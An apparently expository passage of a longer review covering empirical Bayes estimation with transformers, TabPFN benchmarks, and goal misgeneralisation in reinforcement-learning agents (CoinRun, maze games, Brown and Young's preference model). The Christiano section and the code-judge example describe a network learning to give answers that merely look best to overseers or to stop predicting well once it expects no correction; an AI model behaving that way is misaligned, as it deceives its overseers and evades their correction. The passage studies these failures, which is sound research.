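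1. Choose $k$ rates uniformly at random between 0 and $A$, where $k$ is a constant times $\log n/\log\log n$.
2. Choose $k$ probabilities at random, with every set of probabilities that adds up to one equally likely.
3. Attach the probabilities to the rates.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the exact Bayesian estimator for this collection of priors. With enough training, a sufficiently flexible network would reproduce it. Cannella and colleagues proved that, for some constant $C$ that depends on $A$,

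$$\text{Regret}(\hat\theta; G_0) \;\le\; C\,\frac{\log^3 n}{n(\log\log n)^2} \quad\text{for every prior } G_0 \text{ on } [0,A].$$

Cannella and colleagues call a collection of training priors *universal* if the regret of its Bayesian estimator goes to zero for every test prior. The bound here is only a factor of $\log n$ larger than the best possible rate, which Polyanskiy and Wu had established. Cannella and colleagues also proved that some collection achieves exactly the smallest possible worst-case regret, but they didn't construct one.

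Every training prior in the recipe is a set of $k$ points, but the guarantee also covers smooth test priors, because about $\log n/\log\log n$ points can approximate any prior on the interval almost perfectly. A test prior can therefore lie outside the support of the training collection and still have a close substitute inside it. The same approximation explains why the NPMLE needs few points.

### Thickness and posterior contraction

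The proof relies on a property called *thickness*. A collection is thick if, for every possible prior $G_0$, it gives probability at least $e^{-E}$ to priors that produce nearly the same counts as $G_0$ or as a close substitute for it. This probability may be tiny. In the simple recipe, a training prior resembles the true one if its $k$ rates and $k$ probabilities are all within about $1/n^3$ of the right values. The chance of this is roughly $1/n$ raised to a multiple of $k$, so $E$ is of order $k\log n$, or $\log^2 n/\log\log n$.

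As counts arrive, Bayes' rule moves probability away from priors that predict them badly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the distribution of counts under a wrong prior and the true distribution. Leaving out constants, the posterior probability of all priors at least that far away is at most about

$$e^{E}\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first factor reflects how little probability the good priors start with, and the second reflects the evidence against the bad ones. The evidence outweighs the low starting probability once $n\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $E$, so after $n$ counts almost all the probability is on priors with $\varepsilon^2$ below about $E/n$. Statisticians call this *posterior contraction*.

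The good priors can start with very little probability because the evidence for them grows exponentially. Suppose only one training prior in a billion resembles the true one. If each count favours it by 0.05 nats, as in the two-prior example, about 400 counts cancel the billion-to-one odds.

To get from the prior to the estimates, Cannella and colleagues show that the ideal estimate for each driver uses an average of all the priors as that driver's prior, with each one weighted by its posterior probability given the *other* drivers' counts. If this averaged prior predicts counts almost as well as the true prior, its estimates of the rates are almost as good too. The regret is at most about $\varepsilon^2$ times the largest count likely to occur among $n$ drivers, which is of order $\log n/\log\log n$. Multiplying this by $E/n$ gives the bound in the theorem.

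As with the NPMLE, the averaged prior need not look like the true one, because contraction concerns only the distribution of counts.

### Why longer inputs eventually stop helping

A network trained on 512 counts can also accept 2,048, since a transformer has no fixed input length. In Teh and colleagues' tests, longer inputs lowered the regret, but regret can stop falling when inputs are very long. Cannella and colleagues explain this by what the network can detect about its input.

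Without information about order, each estimate depends only on the driver's own count and on the share of drivers with each count. If every count in a sequence appears four times instead of once, the shares don't change, and neither do the estimates. The network therefore treats 2,048 counts as though they were 512 counts with the same shares. In the idealised version of this argument, the network's posterior is

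$$\Pi^{\alpha}(G \mid X) \;\propto\; \Pi(G)\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n_{\text{test}}} f_G(X_i)\Big)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n_{\text{test}}},$$

where $\Pi(G)$ is the training probability of the prior $G$, $f_G(X_i)$ is the probability it gives to count $X_i$, and $n_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the new input. This is a *fractional posterior*, in which each observation has only a fraction of its normal weight. With $\alpha = 1/4$, evidence that should give odds of 3,000 to 1 gives odds of only about 7 to 1.

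Longer inputs still help somewhat, because they give more accurate shares. But the network's uncertainty about the prior never falls below what 512 counts would justify. The bound on its regret stays at about $1/n$, up to logarithms, instead of falling to about $1/n_{\text{test}}$. The NPMLE gives every count its full weight, which is probably why it caught up with Teh and colleagues' networks on long sequences.

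Cannella and colleagues tested this explanation on networks trained at several lengths. They compared each network's estimates on longer inputs with exact fractional posteriors for many values of $\alpha$. The closest match was at $\alpha \approx n/n_{\text{test}}$, as predicted.

### Training on a short list of priors

Those networks had trained on only a few priors, so the experimenters could calculate the exact Bayesian estimates. Each network had a list of $m = 2$, 5 or 10 priors, so $m$ is the task diversity at this higher level. The experimenters generated 2,000 lists of each size with the random recipe and chose those on which the exact estimator had the highest regret, so that its regret would be much larger than any small error by the network. Each network trained for 200,000 steps, taking the priors on its list in turn.

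For all three values of $m$, the gap between the network's estimates and the exact ones was small compared with the exact estimator's regret. The networks behaved like the memorising predictor, but with the list of training priors in place of the list of training tasks. This supports the assumption that a transformer can learn the Bayesian estimator for its training collection, at least when the collection is small.

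A short list of priors isn't thick, however, because most priors aren't similar to any on the list. In the two-prior example, the ideal network never estimates a rate above 3, even if every driver in a new country makes 10 claims a year. Thickness requires many widely spread training priors, much as networks trained on spherical caps needed enough tasks from a wide enough region.

The experiment doesn't show whether there is a task-diversity threshold at this level, because the longest list had ten priors and the comparison with the exact estimator used sequences from priors on the list. Looking for a threshold would require fixed lists with $m$ in the hundreds or thousands and tests on new priors. The networks trained on the full recipe received new random priors throughout training. One of them, with $k = 10$ and $A = 50$, beat the NPMLE on both neural and grid priors at the training length,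 although Cannella and colleagues expect more carefully designed collections to do better.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian estimator. It guarantees the performance of a transformer only if training brings the network close to that estimator, and Cannella and colleagues have experimental support for this but no proof. They did work out how much training data would be enough for a different learner, which can fit any rule that ignores the order of the counts. The number of training sequences is

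$$M = \exp\!\Big(O\big(\tfrac{\log^2 n}{\log\log n}\big)\Big),$$

which grows faster than any power of $n$. If the unknown constant in the exponent were 1, going from 512 counts per sequence to 5,120 would take about 350,000 times as many sequences. The figure is so large because this learner works like a lookup table. For each possible collection of counts, it averages the answers from training sequences with exactly those counts, and it learns nothing from similar ones. A transformer can use similarities between sequences, so it may need far less data, but there is no better bound yet.

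The guarantee also assumes that the noise is Poisson. If one accident often led to several claims, the counts would vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, and the network would treat the extra variation as differences between drivers. Cannella and colleagues prove a similar theorem for Gaussian noise, but the developer still has to know which kind of noise to simulate.

The limit on the rates is easier to relax. If very high rates are exponentially rare, a version of the recipe with more points on a wider interval has a regret of at most order $\log^4 n/n$. Teh and colleagues also trained networks with a random upper limit between 10 and 150. These networks had 19% to 23% more regret than networks trained with the correct limit of 50, but still less than the NPMLE.

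### Prior-fitted networks in practice

TabPFN applies the same idea to whole tables. It is a *prior-fitted network*, Müller and colleagues' term for a network trained on data sets drawn from a chosen prior. Tables present a much larger space of problems, which Cannella and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover, so the evidence for TabPFN comes from benchmarks.

Those results have improved quickly. The first version of TabPFN handled tables with up to 100 columns. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) describes the current version, which handles up to 6,000. Its family of models ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar Google network with about 400 million weights, also trained only on synthetic tables. TabPFN-3.5 leads the basic version of TabFM by 84 points on TabArena's Elo scale, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons.

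Both networks' developers pay close attention to what their synthetic tables cover. Kong and colleagues jointly vary table size, column types, missing entries and noise, partly to keep the benchmark tables inside the support of the training distribution. This variation serves a similar purpose to thickness, but without a proof that the coverage is sufficient.

TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on the BeyondArena benchmark, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do better on *grouped*, *temporal* and very large tables. In grouped tables, the rows to predict come from a group absent from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital, and in temporal tables they come from a later period. On grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of its rivals.

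For this version, Prior Labs added synthetic tables in which the test rows come from a different group than the labelled rows, and performance on grouped tables improved. But the new version also has a wider network and encodes the entries differently, so the improvement can't be credited to the training tables alone. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) raises the same problem about an earlier version of TabPFN, whose developers had changed both the training tables and the network.

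## What the theory predicts about untested goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some outcomes of its actions, and more than one goal may fit the same rewards. The theory of tasks and priors can help predict which goal the agent will pursue in new situations, but applying it first requires matching its terms to parts of the agent's training.

### From tasks to goals

In the regression experiment, a task was a hidden vector of weights, and each example gave evidence about it. For an agent, the hidden parameter is the goal. A training environment is an observation, because its rewards show which behaviour serves that goal. A reward scheme is one draw from a distribution of goals that developers or users might want an agent to pursue.

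| Regression | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden weights | Goal |
| One example | One training environment and its rewards |
| One training task | One reward scheme |
| The Gaussian distribution of tasks | The distribution of possible goals |
| Memorising predictor | An agent that picks the closest of its training goals |
| Ridge regression | An agent that works out a new goal from evidence |

"Goal" here describes behaviour. An agent has the goal of reaching a coin if its actions suit that goal across many situations, whether or not any part of the network represents coins.

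Some agents infer their goal from context. An assistant that gets a new instruction from each user is trained on many goals, and its weights can encode something like a prior over them. The earlier results about thresholds and support might then apply to goals too.

Other agents have a goal fixed in their weights. If a developer trains a game-playing agent on 10,000 levels with one reward scheme, every level is an observation of the same goal. The whole training run is then a single draw from the distribution of goals, which isn't enough to estimate a prior. Similarly, an insurer with one policyholder could eventually learn that driver's claim rate, but not how rates vary between drivers. If several goals fit the rewards equally well, the network's design, the training algorithm or earlier training must determine which one the agent learns. Many systems fall between these two cases. For example,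 a language model first learns from text by many writers with different aims, which may give it a range of personas before any reward training begins.

### Two goals and 10,000 levels

Suppose a game rewards an agent for reaching a coin, and the agent might learn either "reach the coin" or "go right". Suppose also that its bias before training favours "go right" by 4 to 1, perhaps because a direction is easier to represent than an object.

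If every level has the coin at the right-hand end, both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. Each level multiplies the odds by 1, so after 10,000 levels they are still 4 to 1.

If 2% of the levels have the coin somewhere else, those 200 levels help distinguish the two goals, and the other 9,800 still don't change the odds. Suppose the evidence from each of the 200 is weak, only 1.1 times as probable under "reach the coin" as under "go right". Together they multiply the odds by $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. The odds go from 4 to 1 against "reach the coin" to about 47 million to 1 in its favour.

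*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines *goal-environment ambiguity* as the case where exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both the intended and the unintended goal under every training condition. The unintended goal *substantially diverges* from the intended one if, under some other condition, every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal performs very badly on the intended one.

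Friedl and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold, some agents that perform optimally in training will competently pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. A training method that could produce any optimal agent could therefore produce one of these. An agent that always pursues the unintended goal performs optimally throughout training, so training results cannot rule it out. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, so the proof shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is.

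One example is a system trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system might learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in the training labels, training favors predicting what the engineer would say, because that earns more reward than being right.

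The four predictions below are inferences from the regression and urn results, except where a named source states part of one.

### Prediction 1: more environments help only if they separate the candidate goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. Such a level never penalises an agent for pursuing the unintended goal optimally, so adding more of them doesn't help rule out that goal.

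Research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer infers an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour, reaches a similar conclusion. In a single fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions may explain the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some differences between these functions never affect behaviour, such as counting reward in cents instead of dollars. Other differences matter because they lead to different behaviour in other environments. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose how actions change the environment can remove this second kind of ambiguity with only a small, logarithmic number of experiments.

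According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if they differ enough in how actions change the world or in how heavily the expert discounts later rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that an agent can act well in new environments under a weaker condition than exact identification. Similarly, insurance forecasts can be accurate even when the prior is poorly known.

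The simple theory predicts that training on more levels with the coin always at the right will not make agents steadily more likely to follow the coin when it is moved. This prediction could fail if varied scenery made coins easier to recognise, because the extra levels would then change the learner's bias, which the theory treats as fixed.

### Prediction 2: where environments do not separate the goals, the learner's bias chooses, and chooses consistently

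If the evidence leaves the odds between two goals unchanged, the goal with the higher prior probability remains more probable. Networks with the same design and training method should therefore usually end up with the same goal, even when their random starting weights differ. The prediction fails if runs that differ only in the random seed split between the goals.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence against consistency. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and tested them on more than 10 million episodes that made them choose between an object's colour and its shape. The agents had learned to detect the goal object through one arbitrary colour channel of the image. Retraining with a different random seed could change an agent's preference.

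This result is still compatible with a weaker version of the prediction. A strong bias should produce the same goal in nearly every run, while with a weak one the goal should vary by chance. Gibson and colleagues saw something similar near their critical number of Markov chains, where the random starting weights determined which circuit formed early. But a theory that allows both outcomes explains little unless researchers measure the bias before they see which goal the network learns. Elmoznino and colleagues' "just-so story" objection to freely chosen priors applies here too.

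### Prediction 3: with few training goals, a new goal is treated as an old one, and with many it is inferred

This prediction concerns agents that infer their goal from context. Suppose an assistant was trained only with users who wanted maximum speed, scored +1, and users who wanted maximum care, scored −1. A new user's preference is 0.4. If the assistant behaves like the memorising predictor in the earlier worked example, it will be nearly certain after four pieces of feedback that this user wants maximum speed. An assistant trained with users who had many different preferences should instead settle near 0.4.

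The prediction would be wrong if agents trained on a handful of goals learned intermediate goals as accurately as agents trained on thousands. It would also be wrong if agents trained on thousands of widely spread goals kept choosing the nearest training goal. The theory doesn't predict how many goals are enough. The regression thresholds were in the thousands of tasks and depended on the network and the number of hidden weights, and nobody knows how many hidden parameters a realistic goal has.

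Even an agent trained on many goals cannot use evidence to distinguish between goals that would produce the same evidence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that if a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviours, interaction can reveal at most one bit about the goal. Identifying one of a hundred equally likely goals takes about 6.6 bits. If fifty goals lead to each behaviour, even a perfect observer is left with fifty candidates, and their relative odds are unchanged.

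### Prediction 4: goals that differ along directions training never varied are handled badly

Suppose a delivery robot must learn from feedback how much each customer cares about speed, energy use and noise. In training, customers differed on speed and energy use, but none cared about noise. A new customer cares about all three equally, so the true weights are (1, 1, 1). If the robot learns as linear attention does, it will settle on (1, 1, 0), however much feedback it receives.

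A robot that learned to limit noise as quickly as it learned a new balance of speed and energy use would refute the prediction. The test must account for all of the network's training. For example, if a language model was trained on thousands of complaints about noisy neighbours, its training included variation in how much noise matters, even if its reward training never included noise.

The prediction is based on a solved model of linear attention and a few experiments with small transformers, all on regression tasks. No one yet knows whether goals in large networks combine like vectors.

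### Christiano's argument about priors

According to Prediction 2, when training supports several goals equally well, the learner's prior determines which one the learner adopts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a neural network's prior may generalise worse than a person's. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review of his argument, describes two concerns.

One untested goal is to answer questions accurately when people can't check the answers. A network might learn this goal, or it might learn to give whatever answer would look best to its overseers. The two policies can give the same answer to every question that people can check. Christiano suggests that the second policy may be simpler, because it deals only with information that people can verify. If so, a network biased towards simplicity would favour it.

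He also worries that a network might learn some simple, unrelated goal and make good predictions only as a means to it. Such a network might stop predicting well once it expected no further correction.

Christiano proposes giving the system a human prior. Beth Barnes, who developed the idea further, illustrates it with a set of labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "a husky is any picture with a white lower half" fit these photos equally well. A network may learn the second rule, even though a person would find the first far more plausible.

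The proposal collects such rules and background facts into a document, $Z$. People judge how plausible $Z$ is and how probable each known answer $y_i$ to a question $x_i$ would be if $Z$ were true. The system then searches for the document that maximises

$$\log P_{\text{human}}(Z) + \sum_i \log P_{\text{human}}(y_i \mid x_i, Z).$$

People use the winning document to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network trained to imitate them answers the rest. The network never has to generalise from old questions to a different kind of question, because people have already done this. In empirical Bayes terms, people supply the prior, which a single training run cannot provide.

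The main objection is that $Z$ could be far too large for anyone to read, because to compete with an ordinary network it must contain everything useful that the network would have learned. A person might need only a small part of $Z$ to answer one question, but judging the plausibility of the whole is harder. Christiano at first hoped that another model could present a huge $Z$ in small pieces, but later concluded that $Z$ would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network itself. Another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, thinks $Z$ is likely to end up as the network's weights. People would then have to understand those weights, which is already the aim of *interpretability* research. Barnes has said that no version she and her colleagues had in mind seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right.

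Human priors can also be poor, especially for long combinations of claims. But for a simple case such as the husky, the human prior is clearly better than the network's, and it may also be better for many everyday goals.

### Where the analogy breaks

The coin calculation treated each level as evidence about the goal. But reward measures how well a policy did, and unlike a likelihood it is not the probability of an observation under some hypothesis. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, repair the analogy by using $e^{-\text{regret}}$ in place of the likelihood. Regret here is the reward a policy loses compared with the best one. The result is the same trade-off that Carroll and colleagues described for regression, with regret in place of loss. A simpler policy has the advantage until the number of episodes,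 $n$, reaches a critical value given by

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G},$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is again the complexity gap and $\Delta G$ is the gap in average regret.

Suppose the coin is worth 1, "go right" earns nothing when the coin is elsewhere, and the complexity gap is 100, a number chosen for illustration.

| Levels with the coin elsewhere | Regret gap | Episodes before "reach the coin" is preferred |
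| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.02 | about 55,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | about 670,000 |
| None | 0 | Never |

After one episode on each of 10,000 levels, the Bayesian observer in the earlier calculation was almost certain of "reach the coin", but this learner would still prefer "go right" with the same 200 informative levels. Its answer also depends on the scale of the rewards, while ordinary likelihoods have no such adjustable scale. Making the coin worth 2 doesn't change which policy is best, but it cuts the 55,000 episodes to about 25,000.

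Training may also stop before it reaches the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can pursue the unintended goal in every level and still count as nearly optimal if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall in reward. With the coin elsewhere in 2% of levels, "go right" loses at most 0.02 per level on average, so training could stop there if the allowed shortfall is 0.02. In CoinRun, a game much like this example, 2% was enough to prevent the problem, so this worst case does not always occur.

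Agents also influence their own data, whereas in the regression experiment the next example didn't depend on the network's last prediction. An agent that always runs right may never touch a coin on the left, and so never learn that touching it earns a reward. The 200 informative levels then have little effect unless the agent sometimes explores.

Elliott and colleagues correct for this by weighting each episode by its probability under the policy being judged, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the current policy turns left in 1% of episodes and another policy always does, each left-turning episode counts 100 times when judging the other policy. If the current policy never turns left, there are no left-turning episodes to reweight. Their main theorem also requires that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting point. This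 holds in deterministic environments but often fails where outcomes depend on chance. It is still an open question how closely ordinary gradient-based training follows this theory.

Developers can also choose training environments that expose a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, so an agent that only goes right would soon face levels with the coin on the left. They prove that an agent trained to within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the available levels. The guarantee requires that some of these levels separate the goals and that the reward is correct on those levels.

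## Goals in reinforcement-learning agents: the evidence

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

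### How often the agents ignored the coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, the trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

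In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible. Their agents scored almost the same either way, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin a little less often than they would have if it had been invisible. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) examined the internal state of a CoinRun agent and found signs that it does not represent the coin at all. That would make sense, because during training the agent could learn nothing from the coin that it could not learn from the wall beside it.

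### More levels and different levels

Prediction 1 was that extra levels help only if they separate the candidate goals. Shah and colleagues drew their training levels from a set of almost 100 million, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, and their agents ignored the coin too. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups used different training algorithms, but the much larger set of levels evidently did not teach the agents to pursue the coin.

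Agents pursued the coin far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues instead moved the coin a short distance in many levels. They kept it in the rightmost 20% of the level and varied its position in steps of 10% of the level's length, which allowed three positions, two of them short of the end. Agents trained this way found coins anywhere in the level, including far to the left of any coin they had trained on.

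The agent's behavior was harder to correct in a similar maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go there. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Prediction 1 covers which levels help, but not how many an agent needs.

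Shah and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. Their agent collects apples in a small grid while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, kept gathering shields in longer tests even after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which include time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had plenty of practice, but almost none without monsters.

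### Features that never varied in training

Another of Shah and colleagues' examples comes closer to Prediction 4, that agents will handle goals badly if those goals differ from the trained ones in ways that never varied during training. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. During training, a partner bot often showed it the correct order. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

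The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had evidence that the partner was wrong. But the partner had never been wrong in training, and the agent had not learned to respond to such evidence. This resembles the failure in Prediction 4, although here the partner's reliability changed rather than the goal.

Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask the user for exactly two unknown numbers. Gopher extrapolated correctly to problems with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" before answering.

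### How rare the informative levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. The cheese is usually in one corner in the *corner game* and on a dish in the *dish game*. In the *chest game*, the agent earns rewards for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Keys are usually scarce, so collecting every key is a good strategy. In the distinguishing levels, keys are plentiful, and an agent that keeps collecting them wastes time.

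Ordinary training, which samples levels at random, produced the right goal when about 1% of levels were distinguishing in the dish game and about 10% in the other two games. A training run in the corner game used roughly 1.6 million levels, so at 1% the agent met about 16,000 levels with the cheese away from the corner and still learned to go to the corner. The ideal observer in the earlier coin calculation needed fewer than 200 informative levels. Agents learn much less efficiently, perhaps because they explore too little.

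Ordinary training became only slightly more reliable in the dish game when it ran for much longer. Elliott and colleagues' formula implies that longer training should make up for rarer informative levels almost in proportion, so this result is evidence against the formula as a description of ordinary training.

### Training on the levels where the agent falls short

The regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested store 4,096 levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score, and train the agent on them repeatedly. The simpler method can only replay levels it has already sampled. The more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of these levels, for instance by moving a wall.

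When 1% of levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner game, where ordinary training failed. The best version of ACCEL succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. ACCEL could learn the right goal even with no distinguishing levels at the start, provided its edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

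That best version used the highest possible score on every level, which the researchers had calculated but which real systems usually lack. Without it, a method has to rely on the agent's highest score so far. This worked badly in the chest game, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels with many keys and few chests, so its best score there was a poor estimate of the highest possible score. The agent's shortfall therefore looked small, and ACCEL passed over the levels the agent most needed.

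Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels with the lowest scores, and the agents failed to become competent at any levels. The lowest scores come from unsolvable mazes, where there is nothing to learn. Selecting levels by high regret avoids these mazes, because regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, which is zero when a maze can't be solved.

### Which feature an agent follows

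Prediction 2 was that when training leaves several goals open, the learner's bias consistently determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 clear choices, so they followed colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues report that the unintended behaviour in their experiments was consistent across random seeds, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed could change an agent's preference.

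Even parts of the same agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agents had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall where the coin used to be, whether or not there was a coin. Langosco and colleagues then let agents pass through that wall. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stayed at the wall, but in all 114 cases it kept moving right. Both parts learned from the same levels, so the difference must come from how each part learns.

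Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences on a much larger scale. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. They then retrained copies of each agent on a second goal, one of eight red or black objects, for a total of 108 agents. An agent trained to reach red crosses can earn full reward by pursuing red things, crosses or both, so the reward does not determine which of these it learns to pursue.

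To find out what the agents had learned, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first over 100 episodes. They tested 276 pairs drawn from 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. A further 190 agents, trained with extra objects that earned no reward, brought the total to 298 agents.

Training did not require an agent's preferences to be consistent. An agent could have preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses. Brown and Young used three-quarters of an agent's choices to give each object a score, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, not counting near ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences among objects they had never had to choose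 between in training.

Shape usually outweighed colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The balance also depended on the object. An agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things. A general rule such as "networks prefer colour" or "networks prefer shape" would therefore get many of these choices wrong.

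### Goals learned in sequence

Early goals persisted after agents were trained on new ones. An agent trained to pursue blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward in the second stage. Agents whose training goals covered more colours and shapes also pursued a wider range of objects.

When an agent was trained on two goals in sequence and the goals shared a feature, the first interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably, but order had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

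Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It gives every colour and every shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. If two objects have values $v_a$ and $v_b$, the agent reaches the first one with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1},$$

where the 1 allows for episodes in which it reaches neither.

The model then simulates training by moving the value of the goal object towards a fixed target at each stage. The target is about 1.43 in the fitted model. Most of the increase goes to the features that the network learns most easily. For a red cross, about two-thirds goes to the cross shape and one-third to red, while for a red diamond, slightly more than half goes to red. Training on one feature can also change the value of another, to allow for a network that only partly distinguishes them.

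The table shows what this implies for four kinds of training, using Brown and Young's fitted constants. For simplicity, all values start at zero and each stage continues until the goal reaches its target.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
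| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | −0.08 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

In the third row, blue and diamond keep most of their value because the second stage never penalises the agent for valuing them. In the last row, the first stage has already given red crosses a value of 0.60, mostly because of their colour, so the second stage has less left to add. If this agent had to choose between a red diamond and a red cross, the model implies it would reach its old goal first about 51% of the time and its new goal first about 40%.

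Psychologists call a similar effect *blocking*. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young based their model partly on theories of this kind of learning.

### How well the model predicts preferences

The model uses 57 constants, shared by all 298 agents. The next table compares it with simpler versions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero when the two match perfectly.

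| Method | Average mismatch |
| --- | --- |
| Giving every outcome the same probability | 0.368 |
| Using only the most recent goal | 0.204 |
| Using all goals but ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| The full model | 0.151 |
| Fitting feature values separately to each agent's choices | 0.125 |

The last row shows the best possible result for a model that adds separate values for colour and shape. The full model comes close to this limit without using the individual agent's choices. Most of its advantage comes from including earlier goals, and very little from including their order. It correctly picks the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut pairs, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

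Constants fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the preferences of agents with two, which matters more for Prediction 2. The mismatch was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. Estimating the bias from one group of agents and testing it on another largely answers the objection that a theorist can invent a bias to suit any result. However, Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so they can't say how often another seed would have produced different preferences. They also used a single network design, of a kind known to favour shape when classifying images.

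### Agents trained on a vast range of tasks

Prediction 3 was that agents trained on few goals will treat a new goal as an old one, while agents trained on many will infer it from context. The best evidence on the benefits of broad training comes from Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task combines a goal with rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they might disappear and leave a purple cube and a black cube. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

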